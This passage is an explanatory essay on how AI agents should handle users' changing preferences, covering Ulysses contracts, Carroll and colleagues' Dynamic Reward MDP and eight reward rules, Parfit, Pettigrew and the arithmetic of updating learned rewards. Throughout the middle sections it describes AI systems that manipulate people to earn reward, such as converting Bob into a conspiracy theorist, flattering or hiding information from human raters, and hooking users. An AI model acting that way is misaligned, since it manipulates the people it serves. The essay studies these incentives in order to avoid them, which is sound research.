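Some choices, such as having a child, can't be tried out first. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that becoming a parent can also change what a person cares about, so even a perfect report from her future self would come from someone with different priorities. Looking after a nephew for a week helps a little, but it is a different experience from being a parent. Other choices look reversible but become harder to undo once other people rearrange their lives around them. The woman can leave a rented house after a year, but if her mother has sold her own flat to move in, the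 two of them can't simply return to how they lived before.

The house example also has only one check, at the end of the lease. Repeated checks over a decade would take up a good deal of the woman's attention, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) raises a subtler problem. It reviews evidence that people often form their preferences at the moment someone asks about them. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. They also express different preferences depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Asking the woman whether she is still happy with the house might therefore create a doubt she didn't have before. Asking is still worthwhile, but an agent that asks every week can't assume that its questions leave her preferences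 unchanged.

### Commitments that should survive a bad year

In Homer's story, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and to ignore him if he begs for release. A "Ulysses contract" is an arrangement in which someone binds her later self. For example, some people with bipolar disorder sign instructions while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during an episode even if they then refuse.

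Some people who design assistants want them to follow, roughly, the user's latest wishes. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), which presents a benchmark for assistants that remember their users, includes the principle that a user's current intent should take precedence over her historical preferences. This seems right for most requests, such as finding a restaurant when her tastes have changed since last year. But suppose a user has asked her agent not to let her touch her house deposit, and in June she wants to spend it on a car. An agent that always followed her latest wishes would let her. Yet her earlier request was meant for exactly this moment, like Ulysses' order to keep him tied to the mast. The benchmark also treats some remembered facts as binding, so recommending steak to a vegetarian counts as a severe conflict. That doesn't settle what the agent should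 do when a vegetarian who had asked for help sticking to her diet orders the steak herself.

Promises create a similar problem. If the woman has promised her mother a room, the promise is useful only because it holds even in months when having her mother there is a strain. An agent that asked every January whether she still wanted the arrangement would in effect assure her mother of the room for only a year at a time. The answer also affects the mother, but the argument's premises cover only what serves the woman.

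Long projects can feel bad in the middle and still be worth finishing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that studying for a degree is worth 4 points a year to a worker for three years and leads to a job worth 9 a year for the next seven, for a total of 75. Staying in her present job at 7 a year would give her 70. An agent that noticed the low scores after two years and persuaded her to go back to her old job would leave her with 64, less than under either plan. Kanwal and Tran likewise argue that people may eventually endorse things that feel burdensome at the time, and they suggest that a system could help with commitment mechanisms.

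A careful step-by-step agent could avoid this mistake. After two years, finishing the degree is worth 67 over the remaining eight years and dropping out is worth 56, so an agent that compared the two would tell her to carry on. But the agent would have to predict the 67, and the argument for acting in steps was that it could observe instead of predicting. Halfway through a degree it can observe little except that she is tired, so the method works best for things whose value can be observed early.

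The AI also risks repeatedly making changes whose benefits fade as the person adapts. The woman's move raised her housing costs by a third, and a year later she was back at 7. If the agent responded to each return to 7 with a similar move, her housing costs would be more than triple the original by the fourth move, and she would still be at 7. Frequently asking for her score makes this worse if the agent treats every decline as a request for another change. The agent can reduce this risk by asking what she wants to change and accepting "nothing" as an answer.

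None of this requires returning to one-shot value satisfaction. Ulysses didn't want to stay tied up forever, and his crew released him once the ship had passed the Sirens. The woman could likewise tell the agent which decisions to leave closed, until when, and what kind of emergency would reopen them. One-shot value satisfaction mistakenly treats everything she said in the first month as such a commitment, including things she meant as a first guess.

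### Static, dynamic and constructive alignment

Much of the debate about changing targets in AI has little to do with fading pleasure. Some writers distinguish static alignment, in which a system keeps the goals it learned in training, from dynamic alignment, in which it follows what people currently want. Defenders of dynamic alignment argue that people's ideas of welfare and harm develop, often for the better, and that it would be presumptuous to build today's ideas into systems that later generations must live with. They also argue that a dynamic system has to accept correction to do its job, whereas a static one might gain from keeping people's wishes unchanged, a danger known as lock-in.

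However, a system can follow a user's current wishes only if it knows them, which could mean reading her messages for signs that she has changed her mind. She may also want conflicting things at once, such as to exercise and to go to bed. In some jobs, such as warning people away from buried nuclear waste, a request to change the goal is more likely to come from a vandal than from someone with better values. Defenders reply that a system can guard against vandals and still allow some changes to its goal. For a personal agent, privacy is probably the harder objection, because the agent would have to keep monitoring its user.

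Kanwal and Tran go further than either camp, arguing that preferences come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, and that all of these layers change. A snapshot of someone's preferences may therefore capture a passing want and miss a more important commitment. They also argue that people form preferences partly through dealing with the systems around them, so an AI that tries to satisfy a person's preferences also helps produce them. Their mathematical sketch treats the person's preferences as part of the situation that the AI's actions change, whereas standard methods treat them as a fixed standard outside it. Their approach, Constructive Alignment, aims to govern how an AI influences what people come to want, since they think some influence is unavoidable.

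The trial year could help create the preference that the agent hopes to discover. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. They also cite research on how past investment keeps people in failing projects. The woman might decide to stay in the large house partly because she has spent a year arranging her furniture in it.

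The hedonic argument and these other arguments can lead to different advice. Suppose the woman's feelings about every house faded completely but she still wanted to live near her sister. The hedonic argument would give the agent no reason to care where she lived once the novelty had gone, while a defender of dynamic alignment would tell it to start looking near the sister. Or suppose her pleasure in the house never faded, but over four years the agent's steady stream of listings turned her into someone who thinks mainly about property. Neither her ratings nor her stated wishes would show a problem. Of the three positions, only Constructive Alignment treats the agent's part in that change as a problem in itself.

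Kanwal and Tran propose that the requirements for modeling users should grow with a system's influence, so a simpler picture of what people want may be enough for a system whose influence is slight and brief. A fixed target is probably fine for an app that picks a song, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that has access to someone's messages and bank account for ten years.

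## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

A user can tell her AI agent in advance which decisions not to reopen, but her instructions can only cover the changes of mind she foresees. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, a user with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order her fast food. Whether the assistant refuses or complies, it goes against what Alice wanted at one of those times. It could also avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly, but this would horrify the Alice who made the original request.

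Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of such cases and used it to compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should serve. They found that each rule either gives the AI reasons to change people in ways they might object to or stops it from doing much.

### A model with changing preferences

AI researchers usually describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The AI looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total score as large as possible. In the Dynamic Reward MDP that Carroll and colleagues propose, the person can change too. It has five parts:

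- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ (theta)
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the AI's action
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person would judge the AI's behaviour, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because θ′ depends on a, the AI's actions can change her cognitive state. Every R_θ can score every step, including steps where she is in a different cognitive state. For example, a man can judge while sober what his friends should do if he later gets drunk and asks for his car keys.

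Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have. If one policy is best according to all of them, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which reward functions count.

A designer can include θ in the state, making it the pair (s, θ), and write a single reward function that takes both into account. The designer still has to decide which preferences determine the reward. If an action turns θ into θ′, the score for that step could come from the person's preferences before the step, after it, or last year. Carroll and colleagues prove that a designer who has picked a rule for scoring whole histories can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP, if necessary by storing the history in the state, but this doesn't help the designer pick the rule.

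### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist for as long as the AI keeps showing them. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. The two versions of Bob score each step as follows:

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original views | 10 | −100 |
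| Bob's views as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, and the converted Bob wants the AI always to show it, so it is unclear whose preference the AI should serve.

Suppose the AI scores each step by the views Bob holds at the time. Leaving him alone scores 10 a step. Converting him scores −100 on the first step, because the original Bob hates it, and 100 on every step after that. After two steps, the totals are 20 for leaving him alone and 0 for converting him. After three, they are 30 and 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, and over ten steps its total is 800 instead of 100.

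A defender of this scoring rule could say that the numbers are wrong, because Bob would score the first step far below −100 if he really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to keep the conversion worthwhile under the rule, and the original Bob could lower his again. This could continue indefinitely, since neither version has a reason to stop.

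Most people would rather ignore the converted Bob altogether, since the AI made him what he is. But the same table also describes Diana. She is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and wants it to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Plenty of people would side with the energetic Diana, or at least hesitate. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, no rule based only on them can side with both the original Bob and the later Diana.

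### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Real-time reward, the rule that converts Bob, scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step and adds up the scores. It is appealing because the person with those preferences is the one living through that step. Recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time roughly follow this rule, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

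Maximizing real-time reward can even lead an AI to act against a preference that all of a person's selves share. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original self gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the influenced self gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both selves prefer to be left alone, but an AI that does so for ten steps earns only 50 points. An AI that influences the person for nine steps and stops on the tenth earns 185, because the influenced self scores both options higher. Adding up the scores this way assumes that a point means the same thing to both selves.

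Final reward scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with. People often understand a choice better in hindsight, but the AI can influence the preferences used to score it. It would be rewarded for converting Bob even if there were only one step, because the Bob who evaluates that step is already a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

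Initial reward scores everything by the preferences the person had at the start. It is meant to remove the AI's incentive to change those preferences, and it protects the original Bob. But it causes lock-in if the AI first learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist: the AI will keep him one, and if he drifts back to his old views, it will convert him again. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought will go on encouraging them, when he might have come to question them.

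Initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He takes up poetry with his AI assistant's encouragement and hates it. He now scores each step of his life as a poet at −10. But the AI still uses his original scores, which favored this life, so it keeps encouraging him to write for as long as it runs, no matter how miserable he gets. Carroll and colleagues adapted the case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though nobody suffers in the original.

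To make room for growth, an AI could use the inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts reward scores each step by the preferences she would probably have had by then on her own. An AI that follows this rule can't help her develop better than she would have without it. The rule also fails Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the AI makes him a poet.

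Constrained real-time reward is stricter. The AI maximizes real-time reward but may use only policies under which a person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This rules out all influence on her preferences, including the kind people pay for. A tutor or therapist who couldn't change a client's outlook couldn't do much. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this rule allows the AI only to do nothing.

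An AI with a myopic reward picks whatever the person would score highest right now, ignoring later effects. Her future preferences don't affect its reward, so it never tries to change them. But it may still change them by accident, and it can't carry out a plan that takes more than one step to produce a benefit.

With privileged reward, the designers pick one cognitive state as the right one to judge from, such as when a person is calm and well informed, and score everything by her preferences in that state. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The designers need to know which state is right, which was the original question, though the rule has no other serious flaw if they pick well. There may also never be anyone in the ideal state for them to ask.

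The last rule, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these policies, the AI picks one for which no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone is unambiguously desirable.

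Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so an AI that followed it would often do nothing. This is a serious drawback for a personal agent, because a person could become many different people over ten years, and any one of them could veto an action. Doing nothing is also hard to define for an agent that already pays the bills. In the clickbait example below, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, and they admit this is somewhat arbitrary.

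### Planning further ahead, or less far

The AI had to plan three steps ahead before converting Bob was worthwhile, which suggests that shorter plans might be safer. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that partly supports this. It applies to problems with these features:

- There are finitely many states, and chance plays no part.
- The person starts in one cognitive state and can move to only one other.
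- She moves only if the AI takes a particular influencing action, and she can never move back.

Suppose an AI can earn a higher real-time reward per step in the long run after changing a person than it ever could without changing her. If the AI plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change her.

Getting her to change causes a fixed loss, while the benefit grows with every step afterwards, so a long enough plan always makes up the loss. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he changes back when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is much the same. Converting him loses 110 points on the first step compared with leaving him alone, and each later step gains 90, so two later steps are enough to make up the loss.

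The most important condition is easy to meet, since it requires only one version of the person who is easier to please. Over ten years, the person could come to have lower standards or to like whatever is easiest for the AI to provide. The theorem assumes that the AI finds the best policy, and experiments are needed to test whether trained systems discover such strategies.

Short plans have their own problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click but makes the user trust the site less afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives 3 points to ordinary news and 4 to clickbait. After clickbait she is disillusioned and gives the next item only 1 point, though ordinary news restores her trust. An AI that looks one step ahead shows clickbait to every user who still trusts it. An AI that looks two steps ahead starts with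 news, because news followed by clickbait earns 7 points, while clickbait followed by news earns 5. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer plans.

But a recommender that plans further ahead might also discover slower strategies, such as getting users hooked, so no single plan length is safe against every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influencing the person is worthwhile only if the AI plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead.

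It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might choose one video at a time but pick the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are good enough, it will eventually behave like a system that plans the whole session.

### The house that no longer pleases

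The model leaves open what counts as a cognitive state, so θ can stand for the woman's adaptation level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her old flat is worth 0 to her, her present house is worth 10, and a larger house would be worth 15. She is fully used to the present house, so θ is 10 and the house gives her no feeling of gain. Compared with staying, the flat would save money worth 1.5 points a year, and the larger house would cost 1.5 points a year more. Her baseline closes half the gap each year, and moving is free. Her score for a year is then:

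R_θ = value of the home − θ − extra housing cost

The agent plans for the next ten years, and if it does nothing, she stays in the house. The table shows what the agent does under each rule, along with the results for Bob and Derek.

| Rule | Bob | Derek | The woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Flat for seven years, present house for one, larger house for two |
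| Final | Converts him | Keeps him writing until the last step, then lets him stop | Larger house for seven years, then the flat for three |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Larger house |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Larger house |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Stays put |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Larger house |
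| Privileged | Depends on the Bob chosen | Depends on the Derek chosen | Larger house |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Larger house |

The plan under real-time reward earns 12.5 points, compared with 0 for staying put, even though it looks absurd. Her misery at moving back to the flat fades, the savings continue, and by year eight her baseline is so low that her old house delights her. Brickman and Campbell's remark about the advantages of an unhappy childhood follows the same logic.

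Final reward leads to nearly the opposite plan. By the end of the decade, three years in the flat have lowered her baseline to about 2, so she looks back with wonder on the seven years in the larger house. Derek's agent exploits the same loophole. Once he stops writing, he becomes ambitious again and approves of all his years as a poet.

Five of the rules select the larger house because it scores 3.5 points a year more than her present one from any fixed baseline. But she would feel 3.5 points better in the first year, 1 point better in the second and slightly worse from the third year on, for a total of −5 over the decade. Initial reward makes the same mistake as a home buyer who expects the thrill to last. The myopic agent counts only the first year and would buy again whenever something bigger came up. Even ParetoUD, usually the most cautious rule, allows the purchase because the larger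 house scores higher from every baseline.

This agreement disappears if f, the function that turns a gap into a feeling, flattens for large gaps. With the square root used earlier, moving to the larger house adds 2.2 points a year for someone used to the present house, which is more than it costs, but only 0.7 for someone used to the flat, which is less. The case is now normatively ambiguous, so under ParetoUD the agent does not make the move. Under initial reward, its decision depends on whether it learned her preferences before or after she left the flat.

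A fuller description of what the person values would help the agent more here than a ninth rule or a cleverer choice of baseline. An adaptation level is hardly a preference about where to live. Carroll and colleagues doubt that satiation should count as a change in preferences, since someone who turns down a second breakfast hasn't changed her values. The invented scores also leave out what she uses the house for. If having her mother there is worth a lasting 2 points a year, and the flat has no room for her mother, the agent following real-time reward keeps the woman in her present house for eight of the ten years.

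The choice of rule matters more when her values really change. If she decides in year four that she wants to live near her sister, an agent following initial reward will keep her in the house. One following real-time reward will take her new wish seriously, but it may also find it easier to talk her out of the wish than to help her move.

### Parfit on the desires we leave behind

In Parfit's original case, the poet is Parfit himself. From the age of 7 to 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would still want it later. Then the desire faded, though he hadn't decided that poetry was any less worthwhile. Did he still have a reason to write poems?

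Most people would say no. Parfit points out that this is awkward for anyone who thinks a rational person should give her future desires the same weight as her present ones. The usual argument for doing so is that it can't matter when someone has a desire. But then past desires should count as well, and he should get back to his poems. If a desire can lose its force because it is past, it is hard to see why a desire she doesn't have yet should already have full force. (Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, raises doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about.)

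Parfit treats values and ideals differently from simple desires. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man who loves risk and spontaneity knows that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Parfit argues that if the young man now thinks those later values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his present ones, and has to act on the values he now believes are right. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because if he already believed that a particular later view was better justified, he would in effect hold it now.

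Carroll and colleagues compare this position to initial reward, perhaps with an agent that rechecks the person's current preferences before each decision. But Parfit's argument is harder to apply to an agent than to the young man himself. He can't set aside his own convictions, but the agent isn't committed to them and will still be working for him when he is fifty. If it spends his pension on motorbikes because he thinks security is contemptible, the older man will have a fair complaint.

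### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the older man a vote. He treats a person as something like a company made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. When she makes a decision, she should use her present beliefs about what will happen, but value each outcome by a weighted average:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

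Each U is the value that one of her selves gives to the outcome, and the weights α add up to 1.

One of his characters, Aneri, is choosing between conservation work and the police. She values making her own decisions, which conservation work allows to some extent and police work hardly does. But police officers tend to come to value conformity, so she would probably come to value the job more. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that conservation is worth 7 to her now and later, while police work is worth 3 to her now and 8 to the officer she would become. She should join the police only if her present self gets less than a fifth of the weight.

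Pettigrew thinks the weights may depend on how closely two selves are connected, for instance through shared memories and values, and that earlier selves' sacrifices matter too. Another character, Blandine, spent years practising music and studied hard to be able to support herself as a musician. Now she cares only about physics, and those studies have won her a university place. Pettigrew argues that she owes some weight to the selves who did the work, much as a granddaughter might owe something to the wishes of a grandmother who put her own interests on hold to teach her. This directly challenges Parfit's intuition about the poems, but it applies only if the earlier selves gave something up and the present self benefited.

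Weighting by shared values would give Bob some protection. If the original Bob has weight α and the converted Bob has the rest, converting him is worth −100α + 100(1 − α), compared with 10 for leaving him alone, so the agent should leave him alone if α is above 0.45. Since the two Bobs disagree about so much, the original Bob's weight could well be higher than that. But the same rule gives little weight to a future self who has become wiser in ways the present one wouldn't recognize. And if every future year counted equally, a long enough life as a conspiracy theorist would outweigh the original Bob's preferences, as it does under real-time reward.

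Averaging the values of different selves also requires a common scale, and philosophers dispute whether one exists. The advice can also depend on how finely someone describes the options. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. At every point in his life he would give 2 points to being Sophie's parent and 1 to not adopting, so he should adopt. But he doesn't know whether she will be an introvert or an extrovert, and as he gets to know her, his preferences will shift with his beliefs about which she is. When he lists the two possibilities separately and averages his selves' values for each, adopting scores 0, so he shouldn't adopt. He thinks he can deal with this problem. Carroll and colleagues warn that setting new weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans, even if the weights are reasonable.

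### Paul, and asking people afterwards

According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul argues that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self, such as becoming a parent, because they change the values by which one would judge them. Pettigrew's average is meant to supply one, but Paul was not convinced by it. If she is right, an AI has no correct answer to calculate, and it seems safer for it to leave such decisions to the person.

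Her work also raises a problem for a popular test of whether a nudge is acceptable, which is whether the person approves of it afterwards. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and Cass Sunstein that if a nudge changes someone's values, she may approve only because of that change. Bob, for example, would approve enthusiastically. Carroll and colleagues write that Pettigrew proposes requiring approval both before and after the nudge, and they describe unambiguous desirability as a generalization of his idea to long series of nudges.

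Kanwal and Tran want an agent to have more freedom than this, but within limits. One limit is reflective endorsement, meaning that a person looking back with her final preferences shouldn't wish the agent had taken another readily available course. Another restricts how much conflict the agent creates between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments. Reflective endorsement alone has the same weakness as final reward, which is presumably why they combine it with limits on manipulation.

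An AI that recommends only choices a person would later approve of will sometimes have nothing to recommend, because the person would regret every option. Pettigrew gives the example of Cheragh, who has an idea for a novel that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Pettigrew doesn't find this especially puzzling. On Pettigrew's view, Cheragh should compare how much she would value her life as a novelist with how much she would value her life without the book, and ignore how each self would value the other life.

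*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether AI companions should cater to what users want now or challenge them for their long-term benefit. It suggests that designers could add friction, such as barriers that steer people away from AI help so that they don't lose their own abilities. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies Pettigrew's theory to assistants and notes that an assistant that learns only from a user's past preferences gives no weight to her future selves. An assistant that holds her to her present values may also keep her from experiences that would have helped her grow. The paper suggests that quickly updating the assistant's picture of her values could prevent some of this lock-in. That would help Charlie once he began to have doubts, but not Bob, who, once converted, would ask for more conspiracy theories at every update.

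## How often a learned reward should be updated

A chatbot that updates quickly enough to catch Charlie's first doubts would also react to an evening when he was only tired. The right speed depends on how fast a person's preferences change and how reliably their answers reveal them. For a simple learner, we can calculate it with a few lines of algebra.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

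P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, e is about 2.718, and P is the probability that the person picks A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the person picks A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because P depends only on the difference between the scores.

In training, the developers adjust the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If the woman picks a spacious home over a well-located one in 80 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, in favour of the spacious home.

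This calculation assumes that her preferences never change. Suppose she makes 100 such comparisons a year and picks space 80 times in each of the first three years. Then her sister has a baby, and in the fourth year she picks location 80 times. In the pooled record, she picks space in 260 of 400 comparisons, which gives a gap of 0.62 in favour of space. The agent would keep looking for space although she now prefers location as strongly as she ever preferred space. After two more years like the fourth, the record would be split evenly, the gap would be zero, and the model would represent her as indifferent although she had a clear preference in every year.

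Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that standard training treats such outdated choices as noise. Keswani and colleagues saw something similar with real people in their kidney study, where they trained a separate model on each participant's choices from one session and tested it on later ones. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable, the models' errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, even within two weeks.

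Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight if the person has changed her mind, and using a method that tolerates noise if she is only wavering.

### Retraining, discounting and detecting change

The simplest policy is periodic retraining. Developers collect new comparisons every few months and refit the reward model, which stays fixed between updates. Continual online learning shortens the time between updates. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* describes a system that turns users' interactions with a coding model into reward signals, adjusts the model and can produce a new version every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (fragments of text) from many users, far more than one woman's feedback on her household agent would ever provide.

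Frequent retraining also doesn't solve the pooling problem by itself. If every new fit uses the whole record, the three old years still outweigh the recent one.

Son and colleagues therefore give older choices less weight by multiplying each choice's contribution by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of its age. With γ at 0.5 a year, the woman's four-year record gives a gap of 0.08 in favour of location, so the agent would treat her as nearly indifferent. With γ at 0.3, the gap is 0.50, which is closer to the 1.39 that her latest choices imply but still well short of it.

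They tested the idea on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, using direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers without first fitting a separate reward model. Each pair carried one of 100 time stamps. In some tests, one automated judge labelled the early pairs and a different judge labelled the later ones. When most labels changed and the switch came late, weighting the pairs by age predicted the final preferences up to 20 percentage points better than standard training. In other tests, the preferences moved gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, and the weighted method scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for standard training. Adding the time stamp to the prompt hardly helped.

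When preferences had not changed, weighting data by age did as well as standard training, which is a decent argument for using it by default. But the researchers simulated drift by swapping judges or countries, so nobody in these experiments changed their mind. For one dataset, they also set γ using the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know.

Discounting all older evidence equally loses useful information if only one taste has changed. A woman who stops caring about space probably still wants a quiet street. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that forgets selectively. The system keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When a new error exceeds that average, it lowers its confidence about the features of the answer it misjudged, leaves its confidence about other features unchanged, and tries more alternatives where its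 confidence is low.

They tested it on ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models. For each request the system chose one of four answers and saw only that answer's rating. After the initial training, the researchers inverted the ratings of some users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

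| Method | No users inverted | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Updated, always picks its best guess | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Updated, forgets selectively (PEARL) | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| Picks at random | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

The model that never updated did worse than chance when three quarters of users were inverted. The best version that ignored everything older than a certain age reached only 0.560 when half the users were inverted.

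The test doesn't quite match its motivation. The case for selective forgetting is that people change only some of their tastes, but an inverted user reverses all of them at once. The trigger also fires on about 40% of interactions, so it can't be a reliable sign that someone has changed. That does little harm when the system only responds by trying a different answer, but it would be dangerous if an agent responded as readily by putting someone's house up for sale.

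### Lag and noise

Suppose the woman's wish to live near her sister grows by d = 0.1 a month on some scale. Each month she reports it with a random error whose variance is 1, so a typical error is as large as ten months of real change. The agent gives weight a to each new report:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × new report

The estimate trails behind her. Call the average lag L. By the time of the next report her wish has moved on by d, so the gap is L + d. The update closes a share a of that gap and leaves (1 − a)(L + d). Once the lag has settled down, this must equal L again:

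L = (1 − a)(L + d), so L = (1 − a)d/a

The estimate also carries random error, with variance V. Multiplying the old estimate by (1 − a) multiplies its variance by (1 − a)², and the new report adds a² times 1:

V = (1 − a)²V + a², so V = a/(2 − a)

The mean squared error is L² + V.

| Weight on each new report (a) | Lag (L) | L² | V | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
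| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Almost all of the slow learner's error comes from relying on out-of-date information, while almost all of the fast learner's comes from relying too heavily on what she happened to say that month. The best weight on each new report is about 0.28 in this example, but it would be about 0.07 if her wish changed a tenth as fast.

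Better reports help more than tuning a precisely. If the agent averaged four independent answers each month, the variance of a report would fall to 0.25, the best value of a would rise to about 0.4, and the mean squared error would drop from 0.23 to about 0.085. Asking less often but more carefully can also work. With a perfectly accurate interview every January, the average squared error over the year would be 0.42, because the agent would not correct for drift during the next eleven months. With the same interview every six months, it would be 0.09. No interview is that accurate, but two careful conversations a year may well be more useful than twelve hurried ratings.

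The calculation assumes that the preference moves steadily in one direction. When a preference jumps, each report multiplies the remaining error by (1 − a), so at a = 0.3 about a third of it is left after three months. *PREFER*, a 2026 test of personalized review summaries, found that both versions of its system lagged even in a simple simulation, where a user's interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another. The version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better.

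An agent could instead watch for a change point, when the old record stops being a good guide, and start learning afresh from there. But with reports this noisy, a jump of 1 is hard to detect. Suppose the agent raises an alarm whenever a report is more than 2 away from its estimate, and the estimate is otherwise accurate. It would raise a false alarm about every 22 months, and after a real jump of 1, it would have only a 16% chance each month of catching it. The threshold can be much lower if the agent responds to an alarm only by asking a question.

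Squared error also treats mistakes of the same size alike, whatever their consequences. If the agent follows a passing taste in restaurants, the woman might have one dull dinner, so the agent can use a high value of a for restaurants and a much lower one for decisions that involve a mortgage.

### Following a mood that is about to fade

The agent's update rule has the same form as the adaptation-level equation, with the person's latest report in place of her circumstances. An agent that updates quickly may therefore adjust its learned reward to match her enthusiasm just as that enthusiasm is wearing off.

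Suppose she spends a weekend in a friend's garden and her interest in gardening jumps by 1, then halves every month. An agent with a = 0.5 estimates the increase at 0.5 for the first two months, which might be long enough to order a greenhouse. With a = 0.1, its estimate never rises above about 0.15. But if the new interest is permanent, the agent with a = 0.5 registers 94% of it after four months, while the agent with a = 0.1 needs seven months to register half. The first report is the same in both cases, so no choice of a lets the agent tell them apart at that point.

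The same ambiguity appears in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that build profiles of their users. It has 1,554 records of how a user's interest in a topic developed. In 77% of them the user returns to the topic repeatedly, and in 13% the interest fades. A sudden burst of interest is harder to classify because it can come from a short-term need, a news event or the start of a lasting interest.

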